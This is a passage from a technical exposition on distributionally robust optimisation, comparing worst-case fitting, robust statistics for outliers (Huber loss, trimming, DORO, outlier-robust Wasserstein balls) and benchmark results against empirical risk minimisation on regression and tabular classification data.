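|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

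Minimax regret picks B, although C is much better on target 2 and almost as good on target 1. DRO picks C. Neither method picks A, but removing A from the class lowers C's largest regret to 0.01, and minimax regret then picks C too.

The case for DRO is strongest when the loss itself must stay below a limit. Fiechtner and Blanchet note that the DRO solution guarantees a level of performance for every distribution in the ball. A small regret gives no such guarantee, because the best achievable risk may itself be too high. Suppose the railway must keep the mean squared error on each line below 9.5. The minimax regret prediction of 1 exceeds this limit on the erratic line, but the group DRO prediction of 2 meets it. If the limit were 8, no single prediction could meet it, and the railway could tell this before using the model because the lowest worst-case risk is 9.

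A looser limit does not require the full DRO solution. With a limit of 12, every prediction from 0.27 to 3.3 is acceptable. Predicting 0.27 raises the average risk by only 0.005 compared with ERM, while group DRO raises it by 3.24. An analyst who knows the limit can therefore minimise the average risk subject to it, and needs to minimise the largest risk only when the limit is close to the lowest value any model can reach.

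## Outliers and heavy-tailed noise

An observation with a large loss may be a typing error, or it may come from a group the model fits poorly. Classical robust statistics reduces the influence of such observations, while distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) that reweights the data increases it. Both approaches are called robust, which obscures this difference. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the statistician Peter Huber coined the term "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that cope with outliers.

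### One wrong number among five days

Suppose a train is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 minutes late on days with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 cm of rain, so a line through the origin with slope 1 fits perfectly. A clerk then types 50 instead of 5, either for the last delay or for the last rainfall.

One of the methods in the table below uses the Huber loss, which changes from quadratic to linear at a threshold $k$:

$$\rho(r)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12r^2 & \text{if } |r|<k,\\ k|r|-\tfrac12k^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

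| Method | Slope with the wrong delay | Slope with the wrong rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 5.09 | 0.11 |
| Absolute loss | 1 | 0.10 |
| Huber loss, $k=1$ | 1.17 | 0.10 |
| CVaR of the squared loss, α = 0.4 | 6.49 | 0.15 |
| CVaR of the absolute loss, α = 0.4 | 6.63 | 0.15 |

Under squared loss, an observation has more influence on the fitted line as its residual grows. Absolute loss and Huber loss limit this influence. If the clerk had typed a delay of 500, the least-squares slope would be 46, while the Huber slope would still be 1.17. Minimising conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) does worse than least squares because it gives the day with the wrong entry half of the total weight instead of a fifth. It also removes absolute loss's resistance to outliers, as the last row shows.

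None of the five methods handles the wrong rainfall value well. A residual's pull on the slope is proportional to the feature value, so a day with 50 cm of rain outweighs the other four days, which total 10 cm. The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of corrupted observations that can make it arbitrarily bad. It is $1/n$ for the sample mean (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*). It is also $1/n$ for regression with absolute loss if the features can be wrong.

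### Heavy tails without errors

Large residuals can also occur when every record is correct. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom looks much like a normal distribution in the middle but produces extreme values far more often. The table gives the large-sample variance of several estimates of a single location, multiplied by the sample size.

| Estimate | Normal noise | t noise, three degrees of freedom |
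|---|---|---|
| Mean (least squares) | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Median (absolute loss) | 1.57 | 1.85 |
| Huber loss, $k=1.14$ | 1.08 | 1.53 |
| CVaR of the absolute loss, α = 0.5 | 1.24 | 1.89 |
| CVaR of the absolute loss, α = 0.1 | 2.35 | 12.1 |

With α = 0.5, CVaR has only slightly higher variance than the mean under either kind of noise. With α = 0.1, its variance is four times that of the mean under heavy tails, because the fit then depends on a region where observations are few and widely spread. A chi-square ball with squared loss has a similar weakness. It penalises the standard deviation of the squared residuals, which depends on the fourth powers of the residuals. For this t distribution the expected fourth power is infinite, so a few extreme residuals largely determine the penalty.

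The Huber threshold of 1.14 standard deviations comes from Huber's own theory. In 1964 he considered contaminated data from the mixture

$$\bar P=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon H,$$

where $P$ is a normal distribution, $H$ an unknown symmetric one and $\varepsilon$ the share of contamination. Among estimates that move along with the data, his loss has the smallest worst-case variance in large samples. The best $k$ depends on $\varepsilon$, and 1.14 is the value for 10 per cent. This is also a minimax result over a set of distributions, but the worst case concerns the data that the analyst receives, not the data on which the model is used.

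### Contamination before training, shift after it

Blanchet, Li and colleagues explain the contrast by the order of events. If the distribution shifts after training, the opponent moves last and can exploit the fitted model, so the analyst should prepare for the worst distribution. If someone corrupts the data before training, the opponent has already moved. The analyst can then look for a plausible clean distribution behind the data, which leads to an optimistic choice:

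$$\text{pessimistic: }\min_\beta\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell],\qquad \text{optimistic: }\min_\beta\min_{Q\in\mathcal U}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell].$$

The two choices can give very different models even with the same set $\mathcal U$. Suppose each day's weight in the rainfall example can be at most 1/4. The optimistic choice gives zero weight to the day with the error and finds the slope of 1, whichever number the clerk mistyped. The pessimistic choice is CVaR with α = 0.8, and it gives a slope of 5.17 if the delay is wrong and 0.12 if the rainfall is wrong.

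The optimistic fit in this example is least trimmed squares, a classical method that minimises the sum of the smallest squared residuals. Absolute loss is also an optimistic version of squared loss, a result that Blanchet and colleagues credit to Jiang and Xie. Let the analyst choose positive weights $\omega_i$ with $\sum_i1/\omega_i=n^2$, which need not sum to one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

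$$\sum_i\omega_ir_i^2\;\ge\;\Big(\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|\Big)^2 .$$

The two sides are equal when each weight is inversely proportional to the size of its residual. Optimising the weights and coefficients together therefore minimises the mean absolute residual.

Optimism makes the computation harder because the minimum of convex functions, unlike the maximum, is generally not convex. In the data with the wrong rainfall, an analyst might start from the least-squares slope of 0.11, drop the day with the largest residual and refit. The line passes close to the wrong point, so the analyst drops the correct day with 4 cm of rain instead. The new slope is 0.105 and the same day still has the largest residual, so the search stops far from the solution, a slope of 1.

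*From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) objects that the optimistic formulation is "antithetical to a robust formulation" and that its supporters justify it by its resemblance to known robust methods, not from first principles. The formulation does have at least one direct justification. Blanchet and colleagues use earlier work to show that, for estimating the mean of a light-tailed distribution from a contaminated sample, an optimistic choice over a suitable set achieves the best possible rate of error. Part of this error shrinks as the sample grows, but a part of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ remains.

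### Does a Wasserstein ball resist outliers?

Chen and Paschalidis (2017), in *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization*, propose a pessimistic method for contaminated training data. They minimise the worst-case absolute loss over an order-1 Wasserstein ball in which features and responses can both move. If the data can take any real values, this is the same as minimising

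$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|y_i-x_i^\top\beta|+\delta\,\|(-\beta,1)\|_* .$$

Some researchers argue that a ball around the training data, with a well-chosen radius, includes the clean distribution and excludes the outlier distribution. Let $d$ be the order-1 Wasserstein distance between these two distributions and $q$ the share of outliers. Apart from sampling noise, the training data are at distance $qd$ from the clean distribution and $(1-q)d$ from the outlier distribution, so such a radius exists whenever $q$ is below one half. But a ball of radius $qd$ also contains a mixture with twice the share of outliers. If 30 per cent of the training data are outliers, the robust fit must guard against a distribution with 60 per cent outliers as well as the clean one.

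In the rainfall example, all the resistance to outliers comes from the loss. When the delay is wrong, absolute loss gives a slope of 1 at radius zero. A Euclidean ball leaves the slope unchanged up to a radius of about 4.2 and shrinks it beyond that. When the rainfall is wrong, the slope stays at 0.10 up to a radius of about 120.

Chen and Paschalidis tested the method on simulated training sets of 100 observations with 20 features. Each observation had a 30 per cent chance of being an outlier, and the test sets contained 60 clean observations. They varied the strength of the signal and the correlation between features, and averaged the results over ten datasets. The methods they compared it with included ridge regression, the Lasso, the elastic net (which combines their penalties) and absolute loss with ordinary norm penalties.

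| True coefficients | How outliers differed | Best methods |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | Features shifted by about 5, responses by a further 5 noise standard deviations | Wasserstein, Euclidean norm |
| All 0.5 | Features only | Wasserstein with Euclidean norm, ridge and elastic net, about equal |
| Four small, the rest zero | Extra noise in features, responses shifted by 5 noise standard deviations | Wasserstein with maximum norm and absolute loss with a Lasso penalty, about equal |
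| Four small, the rest zero | Features only | The same two methods, with the Lasso and elastic net comparable |

When most coefficients were zero, the Wasserstein ball gave no benefit beyond an ordinary penalty. Chen and Paschalidis note that with the maximum norm, the Wasserstein penalty is the Lasso penalty plus a constant. The method's advantage over squared loss when responses were wrong therefore came from the absolute loss.

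When all coefficients were 0.5, the Wasserstein method, whose penalty is $\delta\sqrt{\|\beta\|_2^2+1}$, beat absolute loss with the penalty $\delta\|\beta\|_2$. Both penalties increase with the length of the coefficient vector, so with suitable weights the two methods can produce the same models. The difference must then come from how the weights were tuned. Chen and Paschalidis report that the other penalised versions of absolute loss set all coefficients to zero in most cases because the penalty dominated. A smaller weight would have prevented this.

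The "features only" settings are also milder than their name suggests, because the outliers had unusual features but their responses followed the true regression line. This made them informative observations rather than errors. The simulations did not include errors like the wrong rainfall, which absolute loss cannot handle.

Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, also applied the method to 88,566 CT scans to find patients who had received an unexpectedly high dose of radiation. They predicted the dose from the patient and the type of exam, flagged scans whose dose departed from the prediction, and compared the flags with an expert's judgement of 200 cases.

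| Method | Share of true outliers found | Share of normal scans left unflagged | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein with absolute loss | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Least squares | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Dose more than 3 standard deviations above average | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Among the 40 most extreme scans on each list, the expert rejected seven from the least-squares list and none from the Wasserstein list. This is useful evidence for the combined method, but the comparison did not include plain absolute loss, so it cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of the Wasserstein ball. Least squares also flagged fewer scans, and a lower threshold would have found more of the true outliers but also raised more false alarms.

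### Trimming first, then taking the worst case

Training data can contain errors and also differ from the data the model will meet in use. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) describes contamination, then sampling, then a shift between training and use. Handling all three requires optimism about the training data and pessimism about the data the model will meet in use.

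In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) combined the two for classification. They first showed how much outliers can harm DRO, using a neural network that predicted reoffending from 5,049 training records in the COMPAS dataset. CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than empirical risk minimisation (ERM), both on average and in the worst demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. They then removed the 200 records with the highest loss under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining records, DRO became accurate and stable. Flipping 20 per cent of the remaining labels at random hardly affected ERM but made DRO much worse again.

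The flipped labels are clearer evidence because they were certainly wrong. Many of the 1,000 removed records may have been correct. Whether someone reoffends depends partly on factors that no feature captures, and this irreducible noise also produces high losses.

Their method, DORO, minimises

$$\min_{P'}\Big\{\max_{Q\in\mathcal U(P')}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;:\;P_{\text{train}}=(1-\varepsilon)P'+\varepsilon\tilde P'\Big\},$$

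where $\mathcal U(P')$ is a divergence ball or CVaR set around $P'$ and $\tilde P'$ can be any distribution. In practice, the algorithm drops the share $\varepsilon$ of each batch with the highest losses and applies CVaR or the chi-square ball to the rest. With losses of 1, 2, 3 and 10 and $\varepsilon=1/4$, it drops the 10, and CVaR with α = 2/3 then averages the 2 and the 3.

The chosen $\varepsilon$ must be at least the true share of corrupted data, and that share must be below one half. The clean distribution is then one of the candidates for $P'$. Because the method takes the most favourable candidate, its objective can be lower than the worst-case risk around the clean distribution. It therefore loses DRO's usual upper limit on the loss of every large subgroup. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the method can also discard a valid group.

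Zhai and colleagues report that DORO improved the accuracy and stability of DRO on COMPAS, photographs of faces and online comments. However, *Contextures* (2025), which presents DORO as its own earlier proposal, warns that generalisation under distribution shift is much harder than DRO itself, and questions whether a decade of DRO methods has improved it. Outliers are still a concern in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026), which addresses both problems in models that predict the time until an event and describes DRO with divergence balls as "inherently vulnerable to outliers".

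Trimming and reweighting do not protect against small errors in every observation, such as those from a thermometer that always reads slightly high. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023), by Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, criticises DORO's approach for this and instead uses a ball based on partial transport. The underlying distance, from *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (2021), is the ordinary Wasserstein distance between two distributions after removing up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the mass from each and rescaling what is left.

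With the wrong delay, the order-1 Wasserstein distance between the recorded and the true data is 9 minutes, because a fifth of the mass must move by 45 minutes. With $\varepsilon=1/5$, the outlier-robust distance is zero. A small ball around the recorded data, measured in the outlier-robust distance, can therefore contain the true data and still allow for small errors in every observation.

Under this distance, a distribution can have a share $\varepsilon$ of its mass arbitrarily far away and still count as close to the data, so without further limits the worst-case absolute loss would be infinite. The analyst therefore has to assume that the clean data have limited tails, and also has to know an upper limit on the share of corrupted data. If the clean data have a bounded $q$th moment, the analyst can use the order-$p$ distance to estimate the clean distribution with an error of order $\varepsilon^{1/p-1/q}$,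 which is nearly the best possible. For $p=1$ and $q=2$, this is the square root of $\varepsilon$, so reducing the corrupted share from 4 per cent to 1 per cent only halves the error.

### A rare group can look exactly like an error

The 50-minute delay might be correct. Perhaps 5 cm of rain floods the track and always closes the line for a while. The best model would then be different, even though the five observations are the same.

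| Slope | Mean squared error if 50 is a typing error | Mean squared error if 50 is correct | Squared error on the wettest day if 50 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (absolute loss) | 0 | 405 | 2,025 |
| 5.09 (least squares) | 184 | 221 | 602 |
| 6.49 (CVaR of the squared loss) | 331 | 242 | 308 |

More data of the same kind would not show whether the pattern comes from errors or real events. If a fifth of all records showed it, a clerk's repeated mistake and a flooded track would explain it equally well. A method that uses only the losses cannot distinguish the two, so choosing $\varepsilon$ in DORO or in the outlier-robust ball means making an assumption about the source of the data. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, both methods can ignore a valid group that makes up a fifth of the population.

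Other information can help distinguish between the two explanations. The railway can compare the record with the signal log, ask the driver, or check whether neighbouring stations reported the same delay. An expert can review the observations with the largest residuals, as in the CT study. If the delay was real, the analyst can add a feature for flooding so that the model can predict different delays for wet days and flooded days.

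## Comparisons with empirical risk minimisation on real data

Whether worst-case fitting helps depends on the noise, the shift and the ambiguity set. Benchmarks can show how often these conditions are favourable in practice, but few cover regression. The largest studies use classification, where the usual measure is accuracy.

### What a fair comparison needs

A robust model can outperform empirical risk minimisation (ERM) for reasons unrelated to the worst case. For example, a Wasserstein ball often amounts to a regularisation penalty, so the robust model may do better simply because the ERM baseline has no tuned penalty. The baseline should therefore have its own penalty, tuned on the same data and with the same number of attempts as the robust model. It should also use the same type of model and all the training data, which the random-split baseline for stable regression did not use.

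The rule for choosing the radius matters because the best of many settings tends to look better than it is on the data used to pick it. Suppose several settings are equally good, and chance makes their measured errors vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. The best of six then looks about 2.5 per cent better than the average setting, and the best of 200 about 5.5 per cent better. Researchers should therefore choose the radius without the test data, and state whether the validation data came from the source or the target.

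A study should also report average and worst-case errors separately and explain how it weights the average. Suppose 85 per cent of visitors to an online shop buy nothing, and a classifier is right for 95 per cent of these visitors and 58 per cent of the buyers. Its ordinary accuracy is 89 per cent, but the unweighted mean of its accuracies on the two groups is 76.5 per cent. A second classifier that is right for 80 per cent of each group scores 80 per cent on both measures, so it is better by the group mean and worse by ordinary accuracy.

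### A simulated regression with a neural network

Tests on real regression data, such as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) on superconductors and anchor regression on bicycle rentals, each cover only a few datasets. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test on simulated data, using a neural network instead of a linear model.

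For such models, the Wasserstein worst case usually has no exact penalty form. But Liu, Jiao and colleagues proved that for a smooth loss, a small radius $\delta$ and an order $p$ above 1, it is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\delta\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\ell\|_*^{\,q}\big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the observation. The robust fit therefore penalises predictions that change steeply when the data move. For a linear model with squared loss and order 2, this agrees with the exact formula given earlier when the radius is small.

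The simulated data had five continuous and five binary features and a nonlinear response. Each training set had 1,000 rows. In some training sets, Liu, Jiao and colleagues replaced a share of the rows with data from a shifted distribution, where both the features and their relation to the response differed. They chose the radius by cross-validation from six values, including zero. They tested both models on clean data and on data with twice the share of shifted rows used in training, and repeated everything 20 times. The table gives the errors for squared loss.

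| Shifted rows in training | ERM, clean test | Robust, clean test | ERM, shifted test | Robust, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.088 | 0.973 | 1.099 | 0.982 |
| 10% | 1.149 | 1.068 | 1.446 | 1.284 |
| 25% | 1.290 | 1.217 | 1.555 | 1.377 |

The robust model had a lower average error than empirical risk minimisation in all 36 comparisons, which covered three losses, two kinds of test data and six shares of shifted rows. However, most of this advantage was present even with no shifted rows. In the last two columns, the gap is 0.117 with no shifted rows and 0.178 with the most. On clean test data, the gap narrowed from 0.115 to 0.073 as the training data became more contaminated, whereas it should have widened if the method's main strength were resistance to contamination.

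A better explanation is that the robust objective reduces overfitting. The network has hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units and thus 1,025 parameters, slightly more than the number of training rows. With so little data per parameter, almost any sensible penalty should help. Liu, Jiao and colleagues limited the network's slope to 10 but describe tuning only for the robust radius. A tuned slope limit or another tuned penalty might have given ERM much of the same gain.

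Their simulated classification task gives another reason to suspect that the ERM baseline was weak. They reversed the labels of the shifted training rows, which should make a classifier worse. As the share of these rows grew from zero to 25 per cent, the robust classifier's accuracy on clean data fell from 86.8 to 83.0 per cent, but ERM's rose from 77.2 to 81.3 per cent. Since ERM improved when a quarter of its training labels were wrong, the original fit was probably far from the best that ERM could do.

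The gains were also much smaller on real data. In a classification test with 3,000 training images of handwritten digits, some distorted and mislabelled, the robust method raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points (about four of 600 test images) on clean images and 0.6 points on distorted ones.

The published margins of error for the regression results are about 3 per cent. Chance alone would make the squared error on 500 test rows vary by about 6 per cent between repetitions, so these margins are probably standard errors of the averages. If so, 11 of the 18 improvements on clean data are smaller than two standard errors, while all 18 improvements on shifted data are at least that large.

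### The intercept correction in quantile regression

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* uses a fairer baseline, a penalised quantile regression with the same norm and penalty weight as the robust model. The two models differ only in the intercept. The robust model's intercept is higher for quantiles near 1, where sample quantiles tend to be too low.

The possible gain is small in simple cases. Suppose an analyst estimates the 90 per cent quantile of standard normal responses from 50 observations, without features. Any value between the 45th and 46th smallest responses minimises the quantile loss. If the software returns the 45th, the estimate is about 0.06 too low on average, and removing this bias would reduce the expected loss by about 0.2 per cent.

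With a Wasserstein ball of order 2, a radius of 0.05 raises the estimate by 0.07 and almost exactly removes the bias. A radius of 0.2 raises it by 0.27, which makes it 0.2 too high and increases the expected loss by about 2 per cent compared with an unbiased estimate. A small radius therefore does help, but a poorly tuned one can easily increase the loss by more than the correction reduces it. The bias would be larger with more features relative to the sample size.

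### Regression when group shares change

A more recent regression test uses group distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) and a shift designed to make ERM perform poorly. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) use TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many artificial tables. TabPFN takes a table of labelled examples and the new case as input, so it can make predictions on a new dataset without further training.

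In the simulation, one feature reveals a binary attribute almost perfectly, and another is a noisy copy of the response. In the most unbalanced training data, the response is positive for 90 per cent of the cases with the attribute and 10 per cent of those without it. In the test data, the attribute carries no information about the response.

If we assume that the first feature reveals the attribute exactly, we can calculate how much relying on the attribute increases test error. The optimal model for the training distribution relies partly on the attribute, and its mean squared error on the test distribution is 0.47 on average and 0.77 in the worst of the four groups formed by the attribute and the sign of the response. A model that ignores the attribute has an error of 0.23 in every group. More training data would not help ERM, because the first model is already optimal for the training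 distribution.

Kim and colleagues estimated groups by clustering the training data and then applied group DRO to about 0.9 per cent of TabPFN's parameters. As the training data became more unbalanced, the original TabPFN's worst-group error rose faster than its mean error. Group DRO reduced this effect under both squared and absolute error. The result supports the method for this kind of shift but does not show how often the shift occurs in real regression problems. The baseline was the original TabPFN rather than a version with the same parameters retrained by ERM.

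### Large classification studies found no general advantage

Regression usually uses tabular data, but researchers long tested robustness mainly on images and text. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) noted a lack of benchmarks for distribution shift in tabular data.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, compared 22 methods on seven shifts in census and traffic data, all of them classification tasks. They tested more than 86,000 configurations of these methods, which included tree ensembles, DRO and methods for imbalanced data. The ranking of the methods changed from one shift to the next. Tree ensembles were competitive but still lost a lot of accuracy, and the results of DRO varied strongly with its settings.

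In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, an expanded version of this study, Wang and colleagues tested 45 methods in 90,000 configurations. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the tuning of its settings affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius did. This is strong evidence against a general improvement from DRO, because the study covers many natural shifts and tunes the ordinary methods thoroughly too. However, it tests classification, so it is weaker evidence about small regression datasets.

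### Average accuracy against worst-group accuracy

Kim and colleagues also report scores for five real classification datasets, with tasks such as predicting high incomes, loan defaults and long taxi rides. Each group combines one value of an attribute with one value of the label, for example women with a high income. The mean score weights the groups equally, and the worst-group score is the lowest accuracy in any group. The table averages both scores over attributes and datasets. XGBoost is a tree ensemble, and TabICL is a pretrained network similar to TabPFN.

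| Method (classification) | Uses group labels | Mean group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, neural network | No | 72.14% | 44.67% |
| CVaR | No | 69.10% | 45.62% |
| Chi-square ball | No | 70.00% | 47.82% |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball | No | 69.03% | 43.22% |
| XGBoost | No | 72.88% | 46.03% |
| TabPFN | No | 73.75% | 47.94% |
| TabICL | No | 73.56% | 47.52% |
| TabICL, examples balanced by group | Yes | 80.05% | 72.00% |
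| Group DRO, neural network | Yes | 76.48% | 71.79% |

On these datasets, the chi-square ball gained about three points over ERM in worst-group accuracy and lost about two in average accuracy. CVaR gained one point and lost three, and the KL ball did worse on both measures. TabPFN matched the chi-square ball's worst-group accuracy without any robust training, and its average accuracy was almost four points higher.

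The comparison with ERM is not entirely fair, because the scores come from two sources. Kim and colleagues trained the ERM network themselves, without a norm penalty, but copied the scores for CVaR and the two balls from *Latent Score-Based Reweighting for Robust Classification on Imbalanced Tabular Data* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). On the taxi data, the eight methods whose scores they copied all have a mean accuracy between 62 and 70 per cent, while ERM, XGBoost and TabPFN reach 75 or 76. One of the eight does not reweight the data, so some of the gap may come from differences in the setup. Without the taxi data, the mean loss relative to ERM shrinks to 1.4 points for CVaR, 0.9 for the chi-square ball and 0.7 for the KL ball.

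The results also differed between datasets. All three methods beat ERM on both measures for the online shoppers dataset and lost on both for the bank customers dataset. With only three training runs per method, gains of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

### A larger radius within one model

Kim and colleagues ran a cleaner test, keeping the model fixed and changing only the radius. They retrained a small part of TabPFN with chi-square balls of different sizes. The second column of the table gives the smallest share of the data over which the opponent can spread all the weight equally. The last two columns add six tests on US census data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan.

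| Radius | Smallest share | Mean, five datasets | Worst group, five datasets | Mean, census | Worst group, census |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 100% | 73.34% | 47.34% | 78.73% | 65.26% |
| 0.44 | 53% | 73.16% | 47.19% | 78.02% | 63.27% |
| 2.25 | 18% | 69.65% | 37.75% | 76.93% | 59.40% |
| 16 | 3% | 69.49% | 37.21% | 76.96% | 59.55% |
| 81 | 0.6% | 69.43% | 37.14% | 77.15% | 60.08% |

Every positive radius lowered both scores, so the usual trade-off between them does not appear here. The largest losses can come from unusual or mislabelled cases in any group, not just the group with the lowest accuracy, and reducing the loss on these cases may not correct any wrong predictions. The smallest positive radius tested lets the adversary discard almost half of the data, so the test does not cover the small balls for which theory predicts that a first step away from ERM does little harm.

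Another method from Kim and colleagues combines a Wasserstein ball over the features with an opponent that mixes predictions from several subsets of the training data. On the income data, worst-group validation accuracy stayed between 70.37 and 70.44 per cent for every Wasserstein radius from 0 to 1. The ball therefore had no measurable effect there, and any gain from the method came from its other parts.

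### Group labels mattered more than the worst case

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 27 points over ERM, far more than any method that reweights individual cases. Giving TabICL examples balanced by group, which uses the same group labels but no adversarial optimisation, achieved nearly as large a gain, from 47.52 to 72.00 per cent. The underlying models differ, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that most of the gain comes from knowing the groups and giving the small ones more weight.

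The gain also looks larger than it would for most regressions because the groups are defined partly by income, which is the outcome being predicted. A model that predicts a high income for everyone is right for all women with a high income and wrong for all women with a low income. Worst-group accuracy here therefore largely measures the balance between the two kinds of error, and a low score does not necessarily mean that the model fits women badly.

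Regret on whole demographic groups gives a different picture. In five widely used datasets, Liu, Wang and colleagues fitted boosted trees to the largest group and tested them on the smallest. In the income data, for example, they trained on white men and tested on everyone who was neither white nor male. They measured the relative regret,

$$\frac{\text{error rate on the target}}{\text{lowest possible error rate on the target}}-1,$$

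and found it to be small. The relation between features and labels was thus similar across these groups, which leaves little for a robust method to improve.

When nobody has recorded the groups, an algorithm can estimate them, but the results depend on its settings. Kim and colleagues tested a method that clusters the cases within each class and applies group DRO to the clusters. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 63.80 per cent with two clusters per class to 43.96 per cent with four, slightly below that of ERM. The accuracy of their own version, which retrains only a small part of TabPFN, fell less, from 72.57 to 68.37 per cent.

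### Why the results differ

If only the shares of two groups change, the risk of a fixed model changes by the change in share times the difference between the group risks. Kim and colleagues show a more general form of this result. In the earlier timetable example, ERM's squared loss is 9.6 higher on the mountain line than on the valley line, so raising the mountain line's share from 20 to 50 per cent adds 2.88 to the risk. A method that equalises the groups' risks can prevent this increase, but the increase is small anyway if the shares barely change or the groups have similar risks.

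Other shifts can remove the benefit. The census tests include models tested in the state where they were trained and models tested in a different state. The next table gives the averages for classification, with the scores for CVaR and the two balls again copied from Tong and colleagues.

| Method | Mean, same state | Worst group, same state | Mean, new state | Worst group, new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
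| ERM | 77.90% | 63.74% | 77.17% | 62.63% |
| CVaR | 76.11% | 66.38% | 73.57% | 60.89% |
| Chi-square ball | 75.88% | 64.97% | 73.36% | 60.92% |
| KL ball | 76.67% | 65.03% | 74.76% | 61.23% |
| Group DRO | 79.79% | 78.00% | 78.95% | 75.99% |

When tested in the state they were trained on, CVaR and the two ball-based methods had somewhat lower mean accuracy than ERM but did better on the worst group. In a new state, they did worse than ERM on both measures. Group DRO kept its advantage there, probably because the imbalance it corrects exists in all three states.

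A change in the relation between features and response often calls for better data. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict high incomes in California and used it in Puerto Rico, where its accuracy was 71.4 per cent instead of 81.7. Adding a feature for how well people speak English raised accuracy there to 79.7 per cent. The remaining drop was 2.1 points, because the new feature explained most of what had looked like a change in the relation.

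The clearest regression gain came from a network with as many parameters as training rows and no tuned penalty. The five classification datasets have about 9,000 to 33,000 training rows, and strong ordinary models already exist for them, so a robust objective that mainly reduces overfitting helps less there. This fits the theory for data without shift, in which the benefit of a penalty shrinks as the sample grows relative to the number of parameters.

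**Tuning data.** Cross-validation on source data can choose a good radius for the target only if models that do well on the source also do well on the target. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured this across their methods and settings. In the next table, R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy explained by a linear fit on source accuracy. The third column gives the share of the accuracy drop due to a Y|X shift rather than a covariate shift.

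| Shift (classification) | Drop in accuracy | Share from Y\|X shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 points | 65% | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
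| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |

Source accuracy is a good guide for the two shifts that mainly affect the features, but a poor one for the others. It is nearly useless for road accidents, where an analyst who tunes the radius on source data is close to choosing at random. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that even a small validation sample from the target helps a lot. Such a sample would also help tune ERM, so a fair comparison uses it for both methods.

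None of the regression tests compares the main ambiguity sets with a tuned ridge or Lasso fit on the same real datasets. Two open-source Python libraries make such a comparison practical. The dro library implements CVaR, divergence balls, Wasserstein balls and other sets for several types of model. The skwdro library provides Wasserstein-robust models that work with scikit-learn, so they can be tuned with the same cross-validation code as ridge regression or the Lasso.
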